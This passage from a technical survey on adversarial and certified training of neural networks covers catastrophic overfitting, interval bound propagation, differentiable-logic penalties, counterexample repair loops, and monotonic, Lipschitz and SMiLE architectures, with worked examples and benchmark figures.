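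They explain the collapse by the shape of the loss around each image. If the loss is nearly a straight line within the limit, a single step finds the worst change, because the slope at the start holds all the way to the edge. But suppose that changing one pixel value by t/255 gives a loss of 1 + t(8 − t)/4. The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to the limit at t = 8, where the loss is 1, the same as for the unaltered image. PGD with steps of 2 stops at t = 4, where the loss is 5. A network with this kind of curve can do well on FGSM's examples and remain vulnerable to smaller changes. In the recorded collapse, the similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point (1 means the same direction) fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

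Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting a PGD attack to changes of exactly 8/255 in every pixel value, which removed much of the variety. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with normal PGD. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the average change smaller, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. Shortening the single step to 7/255, with no randomness, worked about as well when they also stopped training early.

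A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. Single-step training with GradAlign ran for 200 epochs without collapsing, though each run took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Robustness still declined slightly in long runs, which suggests that robust and catastrophic overfitting are separate problems.

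Some collapses are too brief to show up in tests at the end of each epoch. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested a network every ten batches and found that even a successful run had collapsed and recovered within a few batches. They proposed switching briefly to PGD whenever measured robustness drops, which worked even without random starts.

Training does not correct the collapse by itself, which is still puzzling. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches and kept a running average of them. Between one save and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5 per cent,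 but 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness disappeared. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so almost nothing pushed the weights back.

The averaged weights stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan's remedy restores them when robustness on held-out images drops. Pan combined this with a modified single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the remedy, all four runs stayed robust, with average accuracy of 50.45 per cent under AutoAttack. Restoring the averaged weights did not rescue plain FGSM training, where those weights also drift. Both this remedy and the switch to PGD require repeatedly attacking the network during the run. Robustness can vanish even during training meant to produce it, and later training for another purpose can also remove it.

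### Attacks without proof

An attack finds a harmful change to the input, but not necessarily the worst one. The loss it reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum, so measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true figure. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the maximum loss.

Measured robustness can differ greatly between attacks. RobustBench lists a network that scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack and 7.40 per cent under a stronger attack. A modified version of the record network from 2024 scored 75.28 per cent, which would have been a new record, but an attack designed for the modification reduced the score to 73.10 per cent. During the collapse that Pan recorded, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86 per cent.

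Defenders of adversarial training reply that PGD comes close to the maximum loss in practice. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. After years of work on stronger attacks, RobustBench still lists their network's robust accuracy at 44.04 per cent, less than two points below the original figure.

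Wong and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained small MNIST networks and used an exact verifier to compute the true robust accuracy at a limit of 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. With single-step training it was 96.8 per cent, only slightly below the 97.53 per cent estimated using the PGD attack, so the robustness was real. But the verifier could not finish at 0.3, the limit used in training, or handle networks for larger images.

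The best network on the leaderboard scores 73.71 per cent, so it fails on more than a quarter of the test images. Its robustness therefore does not hold for all inputs, and testing it with a perfect attack would not change that.

### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training requires a definition of which input changes are allowed, and robustness to those changes may not extend to others. Two limits are common for CIFAR-10. The first allows each of the 3,072 pixel values to change by up to 8/255, and the second caps the Euclidean length of the change at 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, which exceeds the second limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 satisfies the second limit but is about 16 times too large for the first. Training against the changes allowed by one limit therefore leaves out many allowed by the other.

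*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between such measures. Robustness can also fail against larger changes of the same kind. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost robustness sharply when changes went just beyond the limit used in training, although it kept a good deal of robustness to changes limited by Euclidean length.

Engineers usually respond by training against several kinds of change at once. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes a method meant to reduce both this problem and the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Engineers still have to decide in advance which changes to include, and they may not think of an important one.

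### The cost in accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were 7.59 points less accurate on average, with differences ranging from 0.11 to 15.76 points. Many comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but the 41 exact matches gave a similar average of 7.92 points.

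For some data, a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem about data with many weak clues. For example, suppose one strong clue gives the right class 90 per cent of the time, and there are also 400 weak clues, each equal to 0.1 in the direction of the right class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues gives the right class 97.7 per cent of the time. But shifting each weak clue by 0.2 towards the wrong class reverses their average and cuts this to 2.3 per cent. A classifier that must withstand such shifts has to rely on the strong clue, which limits its accuracy to 90 per cent.

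It is not clear how closely photographs resemble this example. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) reports that Nakkiran has argued that the networks are not complex enough to be both robust and accurate. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues give this some support. Very small networks became accurate with ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, and larger networks did better.

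More data helps too. The record network is about six points more accurate than the 2017 network on unaltered images and almost 30 points more accurate under attack. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one is another approach. RobustBench lists one such combination with 95.19 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 69.71 per cent under attack. That is 1.5 points higher than the record network on unaltered images but four points lower under attack, so the trade-off is smaller but still exists.

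## Training towards a property that can be proved

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the changes that its attack finds. *Certified training* instead minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low enough bound also rules out harmful changes that any attack would miss. Training needs a new bound for every example at every step, so the bound must be quick to compute.

### Interval bound propagation

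The cheapest bound in common use comes from *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it. An input value x becomes the range from x − ε to x + ε. The next layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If c stands for the midpoints of the incoming ranges and r for half their widths, the outgoing ranges run

from W·c + b − |W|·r to W·c + b + |W|·r

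where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU unit then turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Repeating these steps layer by layer gives a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is certain to be robust at that input.

The ranges are never too narrow, but they are often much too wide. Suppose an input x lies in [0.9, 1.1], two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. IBP gives each unit the range [0.9, 1.1] but does not record that both depend on the same x. It therefore gives the output a range from 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 to 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, although x would have to be 0.9 and 1.1 at once to produce either extreme. Such errors grow quickly with depth, so IBP can prove very little about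 a network after ordinary training.

### Training on the bound

Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that the ranges allow, which are the low end for the correct class and the high end for the others. This loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss. Gradient descent can lower it because the ranges are computed from the weights with the same simple operations as the output.

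To see what this does to the weights, let the output of the small network be a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x), with a and b adjustable and not negative, and let the right answer be 1 throughout the range. The largest squared error that IBP allows is

(|a − b − 1| + 0.1·(a + b))²

while the true maximum has |a − b| in place of a + b. At a = 2 and b = 1, the bound is 0.09 and the true maximum is 0.01. At a = 1 and b = 0, both are 0.01. The two settings give the same output for every input, so neither ordinary nor adversarial training would favour one over the other. Training on the bound leads to a = 1 and b = 0, where the bound is exact. Certified training thus makes a network easier to prove things about as well as more robust.

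This does no harm here, but a network may need units that partly cancel each other to fit its data. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out which weights make IBP exact and showed that requiring such weights severely restricts a network. They offer this as an explanation for why certified training reduces accuracy.

A low bound on the training examples does not prove anything about other inputs, so researchers run a verifier on each test image after training. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within the limit alters the answer.

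### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Other methods give tighter bounds. CROWN, for example, encloses each unit's output between two straight-line functions of its inputs, then rewrites these functions in terms of the network's input. In the subtraction example, this shows that both units equal x, so their difference is exactly 0. One would expect training with such a bound to work better, since it penalises the network less for errors that cannot happen.

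In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found the opposite. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits with five different bounds, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. They measured each bound's tightness by how much they could prove with it about an ordinary network.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Changes smoothly with the weights, without jumps | Low sensitivity to the weights | Certified accuracy |
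|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

They also proved that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter bound have a certified accuracy at least as high as the best weights for the looser one. With a perfect optimiser, the paradox would not arise for such a pair. hBox is always tighter than IBP and still did worse, so gradient descent must not have reached the better weights.

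One obstacle is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider the output ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound on this output is 1 when w is between −1 and 0, but it equals w when w is between 0 and 1. If gradient descent is used to reduce the bound, starting at w = 0.5, it follows a constant slope towards 0 and then steps past 0, where the bound jumps to 1 and the slope is zero. The jump can't be predicted from the slope before it. IBP's lower bound is 1 on both sides of w = 0, which is the exact minimum of the output in this example.

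The other obstacle is sensitivity, or how the bounds change as the weights change. As the first layer's weights move along the gradient, IBP's bounds change in straight segments. The bounds from CROWN and DeepZ change like ratios of polynomials, whose degree can in the worst case reach 18 million for a network with three hidden layers and 100 units in every layer. Such curves can have many poor local minima. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the bounds, but improving one feature usually made another worse, and none of their modified bounds beat IBP.

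Later work supports the view that optimisation causes the problem. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow dips. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, this raised a small network's certified accuracy with DeepPoly, a bound equivalent to CROWN, from 36.72 to 38.95 per cent. IBP with ordinary gradients reached 37.69 per cent. On a larger network, a form of smoothing that needs less computation reached 59.34 per cent, against 56.36 per cent for a leading IBP-based method. However, IBP still did better at 8/255, and the tight bound needed too much computation for the seven-layer network that most researchers in this field use.

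Most researchers have instead kept IBP and weakened its influence. A method called MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

(1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(IBP loss)

This mixture lies between a lower and an upper bound, so a low value no longer proves anything, even for a training example, and the proof has to come from the verifier after training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a second network, already adversarially trained, and trains the certified network to reproduce its internal values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the certified network to reproduce the other network's class probabilities under attack and adds an IBP term. When Melis and colleagues reduced α from 0.05 towards 0.0005, certified accuracy rose at first and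 then collapsed, while accuracy under attack kept improving, so engineers can't tell from attacks alone whether they have reduced α too far.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

For the fairest comparison, all the networks in the table below have the same seven-layer design, classify CIFAR-10 images and are tested at the same limit. The figures for IBP come from Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), who retuned and retested the main methods in *CTBENCH*. The other figures come from Melis and colleagues. The two teams used slightly different attacks and verifiers.

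| Training | Limit | Unaltered images | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

"About 0" means that the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The adversarially trained networks may well be more robust than the certified ones, but nobody can currently prove it. For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, by contrast, attacks and proofs together leave less than one percentage point undecided.

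Training for that certainty lowers accuracy. Ordinary training of the same architecture gives 91.27 per cent on unaltered images, more than 37 points higher than AD-CERT at 8/255. A network called SortNet has a higher certified accuracy at this limit, 40.39 per cent, but relies on a special architecture. Both certified accuracies are far below the 73.71 per cent that the much larger network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard scores under attack.

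Progress has also been uneven. AD-CERT improves on plain IBP by nine points at 2/255 but by only about half a point at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods equally, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark, and concluded that progress at larger limits has stalled. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when accuracy on unaltered images matters more. They also note that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Every method did worse when tuned on separate images, so published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

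A certificate covers one image and its neighbourhood. A certified accuracy of 35.84 per cent therefore summarises separate proofs about individual test images, and a new image needs its own proof. Since nobody has labelled the new image, that proof can show only that the model's answer stays the same under small changes, not that it is correct.

### Turning a requirement into a penalty

A controller for a gliding drone might have to pitch down whenever the drone is far above its planned path. Like many requirements, this one doesn't concern small changes to a known input. It has the form P(x) → Q(f(x)), meaning that whenever the input x satisfies P, the network's output f(x) must satisfy Q. Such rules often leave the network some freedom. For example, the ACAS Xu property φ2 only forbids giving "clear of conflict" the worst score.

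A *differentiable logic* turns a rule like this into a number that gradient descent can reduce. In DL2, one such logic, a penalty of zero means that the rule holds, and the requirement s ≤ t becomes max(0, s − t). "And" becomes a sum, which is zero only if both parts are zero, and "or" becomes a product, which is zero if either part is. Suppose the advisory "clear of conflict" has a score of 5 and the other advisories have scores of 3, 4, 4 and 2, where higher scores are worse. The requirement that at least one other score be 5 or higher has the penalty 2 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 6. Raising one of the 4s to 5 reduces the penalty to zero. Fuzzy logics instead use degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and one of them takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or".

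The penalty also has to reflect the words "for all". Flinkow and colleagues do this by combining the logic with adversarial search. Their training minimises the average of

λ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − λ)·(the largest penalty over all x′ that meet P)

where λ sets the balance between the two goals and an algorithm adjusts it during training. They restrict P to upper and lower limits on each input, such as a minimum distance to the intruder and a maximum intruder speed. The allowed inputs then form a box, and a modified PGD attack searches the box for the input with the largest penalty.

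The first experiment used a network trained on handwritten digits, whose outputs had to stay within 0.05 when pixel values changed by up to 0.3. After ordinary training, the network met this requirement for only 0.49 per cent of the inputs that the attack produced. Training with DL2 raised this to 92.38 per cent but reduced accuracy from 99.30 to 96.96 per cent. Training with a fuzzy logic gave almost the same robustness but reduced accuracy to 86.27 per cent, so the choice of logic affects how much accuracy is lost.

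The other experiment used a small controller for a drone modelled on a gliding seed. The controller has six inputs and adjusts the drone's centre of mass. Flinkow and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four requirements. The table gives the share of the attack's inputs on which the requirement held, and compares the DL2 network's prediction error with that of a network trained in the ordinary way.

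| Requirement | Ordinary training | With DL2 | Error, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 34.38% | 98.44% | 1.8 |
| Near the path at a suitable angle: stay in the middle range | 0% | 95.31% | 2.9 |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95.31% | 3.4 |
| Near the path: the output changes by at most 0.3 times the input change | 0% | 71.88% | 5.1 |

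All four DL2 networks met their requirements on every random input tested, but the attack found violations of every requirement.

A low penalty therefore does not guarantee that the property holds. The penalty is an average, so if 999 inputs meet a limit and one exceeds it by 0.01, the penalty is only 0.00001 even though the property is false. Even a penalty of zero would show only that the attack found no violation. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that such methods give almost no formal guarantees, and suggest combining them with certified training.

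### When a penalty of zero is a proof

ART, a method from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), had already used a combination of this kind. It computes the penalty from an upper bound over the whole box of inputs. If the penalty reaches zero, no input in the box can violate the property.

Their example is a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore a nearby object. The inputs are the object's speed towards the car, v, and its angle, θ, and the network computes

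report = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) − ReLU(v − θ)

ignore = 0.5·ReLU(v + 0.5θ) + ReLU(v − θ)

For v between 0 and 5 and θ between 0.5 and 2.5, the object is in front of the car and not moving away, so "report" must have the higher score. Interval arithmetic puts the score for "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and the score for "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. These ranges allow "ignore" to outscore "report" by up to 11.875. The true maximum is lower, at 6.375, because the units share the same inputs and can't all take their extreme values together.

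Training on such a loose bound would change the weights more than necessary, so ART also splits the box. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four smaller boxes, and the largest bound among them is 9.125. ART alternates between splitting the boxes with the largest penalties and taking a gradient step on the penalty and the ordinary loss together. In the example, the penalty reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes. This proved the property for every box, and therefore for the whole original box.

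Lin and colleagues applied ART to 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated at least one of their safety properties. They used DeepPoly bounds instead of plain intervals, and took the training labels from the original networks because the original data were not public. ART produced a provably safe version of each network in about 70 seconds. The new networks gave the same advisory as the originals at 96.10 per cent of test points on average. Without splitting, two networks remained unproved.

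In a second benchmark, a network predicts whether two vehicles will collide and is tested against 500 properties. The benchmark's own network met 328 of them. ART raised this to 481 and then made no further progress, while accuracy fell from 99.87 to 96.83 per cent. The method returns a network only when the penalty is zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen limit, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to meet both conditions.

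### Training again on the counterexamples

A simpler approach keeps training and verification separate. When a verifier finds inputs that violate the property, engineers add corrected versions of them to the training data and train again. Lin and colleagues tried this on eight ACAS Xu networks, using counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. After 20 rounds of training, most of the networks still violated their properties, and some had become much less accurate.

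A 2024 version by Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, described in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, did better. It takes each counterexample, keeps its input and looks for the nearest output that meets the requirement. For example, one small network must output at most 0 whenever its input is at most 0. The solver finds that the input −3 gives 10, so the new training example pairs −3 with 0. The method then generates up to 20 more examples by adding random noise to this one, and keeps those that also meet the requirement. Each round starts from new random weights.

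The researchers tested the method on a household robot whose network rates how appropriate eight actions are, given 28 facts about the room. One requirement was that mopping must have the lowest rating, or tie for it, when a child is within 0.6 metres. They tried five network shapes with three learning rates each, and all 15 runs ended with a proof after 16 to 65 rounds. The networks' error on test data hardly changed.

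The other requirement was that mopping near a person must never be rated higher than mopping near an animal, whatever else differs between the two situations. To check it, the solver had to compare two copies of the network. All 15 runs again succeeded, but they took between 2 and 136 rounds. For one network shape, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the number of rounds from 9 to 136 and the time from six minutes to over 14 hours. The final network's error on test data was more than twice that of the first network. So even when the loop succeeds, engineers may not know in advance how long it will take or how much accuracy the network will lose.

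If the loop stops, the verifier's last check guarantees that the final network has the property on every input the requirement covers, provided the solver's arithmetic is reliable.

The loop can run forever, even when suitable weights exist. For example, the one-weight network f_w(x) = w·x is trained on the input 1 with the answer 3, but its output at 1 must be at most 2. Training gives w = 3. The verifier finds a violation, and the repair adds an example with the same input and the answer 2. Minimizing the squared error now gives w = 2.5, which is still too high. After n such repairs, w = 2 + 1/(n + 1), which approaches 2 but never reaches it. If each repair used the answer 1.9 instead, the loop would stop after ten repairs. The extra examples that Zavatteri and colleagues generate probably help in the same way, since many of them lie inside the limit rather than on it.

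Zavatteri and colleagues accept that the loop might run forever, but argue that it stops with high probability. They reason that a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property, and that learning theory shows a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. This argument seems incomplete, because the theory guarantees only a low error rate on random inputs, provided that training finds a good fit, while the verifier rejects a network for a single violation anywhere.

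## Properties fixed by the network's architecture

A network's architecture can make it impossible to violate some properties, so they need no penalty or repair loop. If a network recommends a drug dose and its last step replaces any value above 10 with 10, no training run can produce a model that recommends 11. Such a *by-design property* holds for every weight setting the architecture allows. Engineers can also build in subtler properties, such as a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes, which comes close to local robustness.

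### Outputs that can only rise or only fall

A network is *monotonic* in an input if raising that input can move the output in only one direction. For example, an estimate of a machine's remaining life should not go up as the machine ages (Francobaldi, 2026, *SMILE*).

The oldest way to make a network monotonic is to control the signs of its weights. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so if every weight between an input and the network's output is zero or positive, raising that input cannot lower any later value, including the output.

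Gradient descent can change a weight's sign, so the engineer has it adjust an unconstrained number m and uses |m| as the weight. If a step moves m from 0.1 to −0.2, the weight becomes 0.2 and the network stays monotonic. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a version by Runje and Shankaranarayana in which the engineer marks each input with 1, −1 or 0. The first layer uses |m| for inputs marked 1, −|m| for those marked −1, such as the machine's age, and m for those marked 0. All later layers use |m|.

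When this simple design uses ReLU or similar units, its positive weights can only combine them into a convex function, meaning one whose slope never decreases, so the output can never level off. Suppose the right answers at the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. A convex function's value at 1 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2, so the best fit by squared error is 1/6, 2/3 and 7/6, which is wrong at all three inputs. Delseny and colleagues call this *approximation error*, the gap between the target and the closest function the model can express. More data or a better optimiser cannot reduce it.

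Negative weights solve the problem. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives exactly 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Both of its weights are −1, and the two sign changes cancel, so the output never falls as x rises. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proved that networks restricted to non-positive weights can express more than those restricted to non-negative ones. It also proved that a finite number of layers is enough to approximate any monotonic function if the units alternate between flattening out on the left, as ReLU does, and on the right. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the early design, not from monotonicity. Training can still fail to find the best function, and networks of this kind have been sensitive to their starting weights.

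### Layers that do not stretch distances

A *1-Lipschitz* function has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so its outputs for any two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs themselves. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, because no layer increases the distance. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have built such layers into increasingly capable networks over the past ten years.

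Each layer is allowed to shrink distances, but if many layers do so, the differences between inputs become very small. Designers therefore prefer *orthogonal* matrices, such as rotations, which preserve every length exactly. They also replace ReLU, which erases differences between negative values, with functions that lose less information, such as one that sorts values in pairs.

Ordinary gradient steps would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) preserves all lengths, but if a step adds 0.1 to its top right entry, it stretches some vectors by 5 per cent. Twenty layers like this could stretch a distance by a factor of 2.7. One solution is to train other numbers and compute the matrix from them. In two dimensions a single angle is enough, since every angle gives a rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves each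 matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices, so every step ends at another orthogonal matrix.

### From a sensitivity limit to a certificate

Suppose the whole vector of class scores is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, and for some image the top score leads the next by 0.5. To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap. The cheapest way is to lower the top score by 0.25 and raise its rival by 0.25, which moves the vector of scores by

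√(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35

The scores cannot move further than the image does, so no change to the image shorter than 0.35 can alter the class. In general, when the top score leads by m, no change shorter than m/√2 can alter the class.

This certificate takes very little computation. The engineer runs the network once and divides the lead by √2, whereas Reluplex needed up to four hours for one robustness proof on a network with 300 units.

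The lead needed for a guarantee depends on how the network's design measures distance. A change of up to 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so ruling out such changes with this method would take a lead of about 2.5. Some networks, including SortNet with its special architecture, are instead 1-Lipschitz when distance is measured by the largest change to any single value. Each score can then move by at most that largest change, so a lead of m guarantees that the answer stays the same if every value changes by less than m/2, and a lead of 0.063 is enough for 8/255.

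### The lead comes from training

The architecture limits how fast the scores can change, but it does not make the leads large. If a network has a Lipschitz bound of 1,000, dividing all its scores by 1,000 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its answers, so it is as easy to fool as before. Its leads are 1,000 times smaller, and the certificates are correspondingly weak.

The two classifiers for the 100 clusters show that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can be right at every centre and still have very different certified distances. When the sign of a single 1-Lipschitz score gives the answer, the size of the score is the certified distance. Dividing the summing classifier's score by 1,000, the length of u, makes it 1-Lipschitz and gives it a score of 10 at the centre μ₁. The nearest-centre classifier can use half the difference between the input's distances to the nearest negative centre and the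 nearest positive one. This score is also 1-Lipschitz, and at μ₁ it is 141/2, or about 71.

Engineers therefore still choose a loss that rewards large leads. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) trains its 1-Lipschitz networks with losses based on optimal transport, a theory of how far one distribution must move to become another. One of these losses pushes the average scores of different classes apart and also penalises leads that are too small. An ordinary network could push the averages apart just by enlarging its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network's scores can separate only as far as its inputs do.

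No loss function can give every input a large lead. Between an image of one class and an image of another, the network's answer has to change somewhere, and images close to that point have almost no lead. Francobaldi points out that only a classifier that always gives the same answer could be robust at every input. So a 1-Lipschitz network has standard robustness by design, but its classification robustness depends on its trained weights, and the engineer has to check it image by image.

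### What the limit costs in accuracy

A sensitivity limit need not reduce accuracy by itself, because dividing all the scores by a constant lowers the network's sensitivity without changing its answers. The limit conflicts with accuracy when training must also give the correct answer's score a large lead. If two training images with different labels are 0.4 apart, their certified distances can add up to at most 0.4, so the network cannot classify both correctly with a certified distance of 0.35 for each. The layers that enforce the limit can also be harder to train than ordinary ones.

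In practice, the Lipschitz constraint has greatly reduced accuracy, and even SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is only 40.39 per cent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz methods have worked poorly with large models and on ImageNet. Their own design scales to between 1 and 2 billion weights on ImageNet and raises certified accuracy by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz models for changes of length 1. On CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small images, it has the best accuracy so far for this kind of network, both certified and on unaltered images.

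A change of length 1 is small when spread over a whole picture. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, spreading the change evenly alters each by only 0.66/255, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. The certificate also covers larger changes confined to a few pixels.

Engineers can also accept a looser Lipschitz bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports 97.1 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with a certified bound of 9.8, and 97.8 per cent with a bound of 10.3. With a bound of 9.8, a lead of 0.5 for the top score guarantees that the answer stays the same only for input changes of up to 0.036.

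### SMiLE: clipping inside an arbitrary network

Monotonicity and Lipschitz limits each need their own kind of layer. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) proposed a more general method, now called SMiLE, for requirements of the form P(x) → Q(f(x)), meaning that if an input x satisfies P, the network's output f(x) must satisfy Q.

SMiLE divides a network into its last layer, which is linear, and everything before it, the *backbone*. Two small additional models compute a lower and an upper limit for each value that the backbone produces. A clipping step moves any value outside its limits to the nearer limit. The last layer therefore only receives values from a known box, however large and complicated the backbone is. SMiLE learns this box and forces the backbone's output to stay inside it, whereas interval bound propagation computes such boxes from the network's weights.

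Suppose the backbone produces a single value z, limited to the range 0 to 4, the last layer computes 0.5z + 1, and the output must never exceed 2. At z = 4 the output is 3, which is a counterexample. SMiLE then makes the smallest change to the last layer's two numbers that removes the violation, measured by the sum of the squared changes. The layer becomes 0.265z + 0.941, which gives 2 at z = 4 and less for every other z in the range, so the output meets the requirement however the backbone behaves.

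The full method does this throughout training. After each ordinary gradient step, a solver searches for an input that meets P and a point in its box that together lead to a forbidden output. It looks for the violation that needs the largest output shift to repair. The method keeps a short list of recent counterexamples and *projects* the last layer's weights, that is, it moves them to the nearest setting that repairs the whole list. After ordinary training, the method keeps searching and repairing without gradient steps until the solver proves that no counterexample remains or a set number of rounds is reached.

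Ignoring the backbone makes the search much easier. If the limits and the requirement are linear, checking a property means solving a system of linear inequalities. In Francobaldi's tests, exact checks of ordinary networks often ran out of time as the networks grew, while the simplified search always finished.

The simplification can also produce false counterexamples. If the backbone in the example never produced more than 1.5, the original output would never have exceeded 1.75, and the repair would have changed the model unnecessarily. Francobaldi found that about 15 per cent of counterexamples were false in networks trained without a penalty on box size. Training without the penalty pushed the limits apart, which gave the backbone more freedom. With the two most effective penalties, the share fell below 2 per cent.

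### What the architecture guarantees and what the projection adds

SMiLE's architecture guarantees that the last layer's input stays within the limits for every weight setting. It does not guarantee the property, since the architecture in the example also allowed the weights 0.5 and 1, which violate it. The property is certain only when the solver finds no counterexample, and then only for the last layer and limits it checked. There is no proof that the repairs will eventually produce a last layer without counterexamples.

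But the proof holds for any backbone weights. An engineer could therefore freeze the last layer and the two limit models, then retrain the backbone on new data without losing the property. In this respect, SMiLE uses training and repair to establish a property that then holds by design however the backbone changes.

Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMiLE on three kinds of task. They trained networks on nine artificial functions, with six random linear requirements for each. For 25 real time series, they limited how much a forecast could jump from one step to the next. For five data sets whose examples can have several labels, they prohibited certain pairs of labels from appearing together. The repairs succeeded for every SMiLE model they reported.

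Francobaldi and Lombardi compared SMiLE with two simpler methods. The first corrects the training answers to meet the requirement before ordinary training. In the worst cases, the networks violated the requirement on more than half of the test examples. The second corrects each output of an ordinary network during use. This always works, but for the prohibited pairs it made the model up to about 8,000 times slower, because every correction required a difficult search. SMiLE took about twice as long as an ordinary network, and its accuracy was usually close to that of the alternatives, sometimes slightly lower. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and they left the careful treatment of rounding errors to later work.

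### Requirements that compare two inputs

The original method handles only requirements about one input at a time. Monotonicity and global sensitivity limits are requirements on how the outputs for two inputs relate. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extended the method to such requirements.

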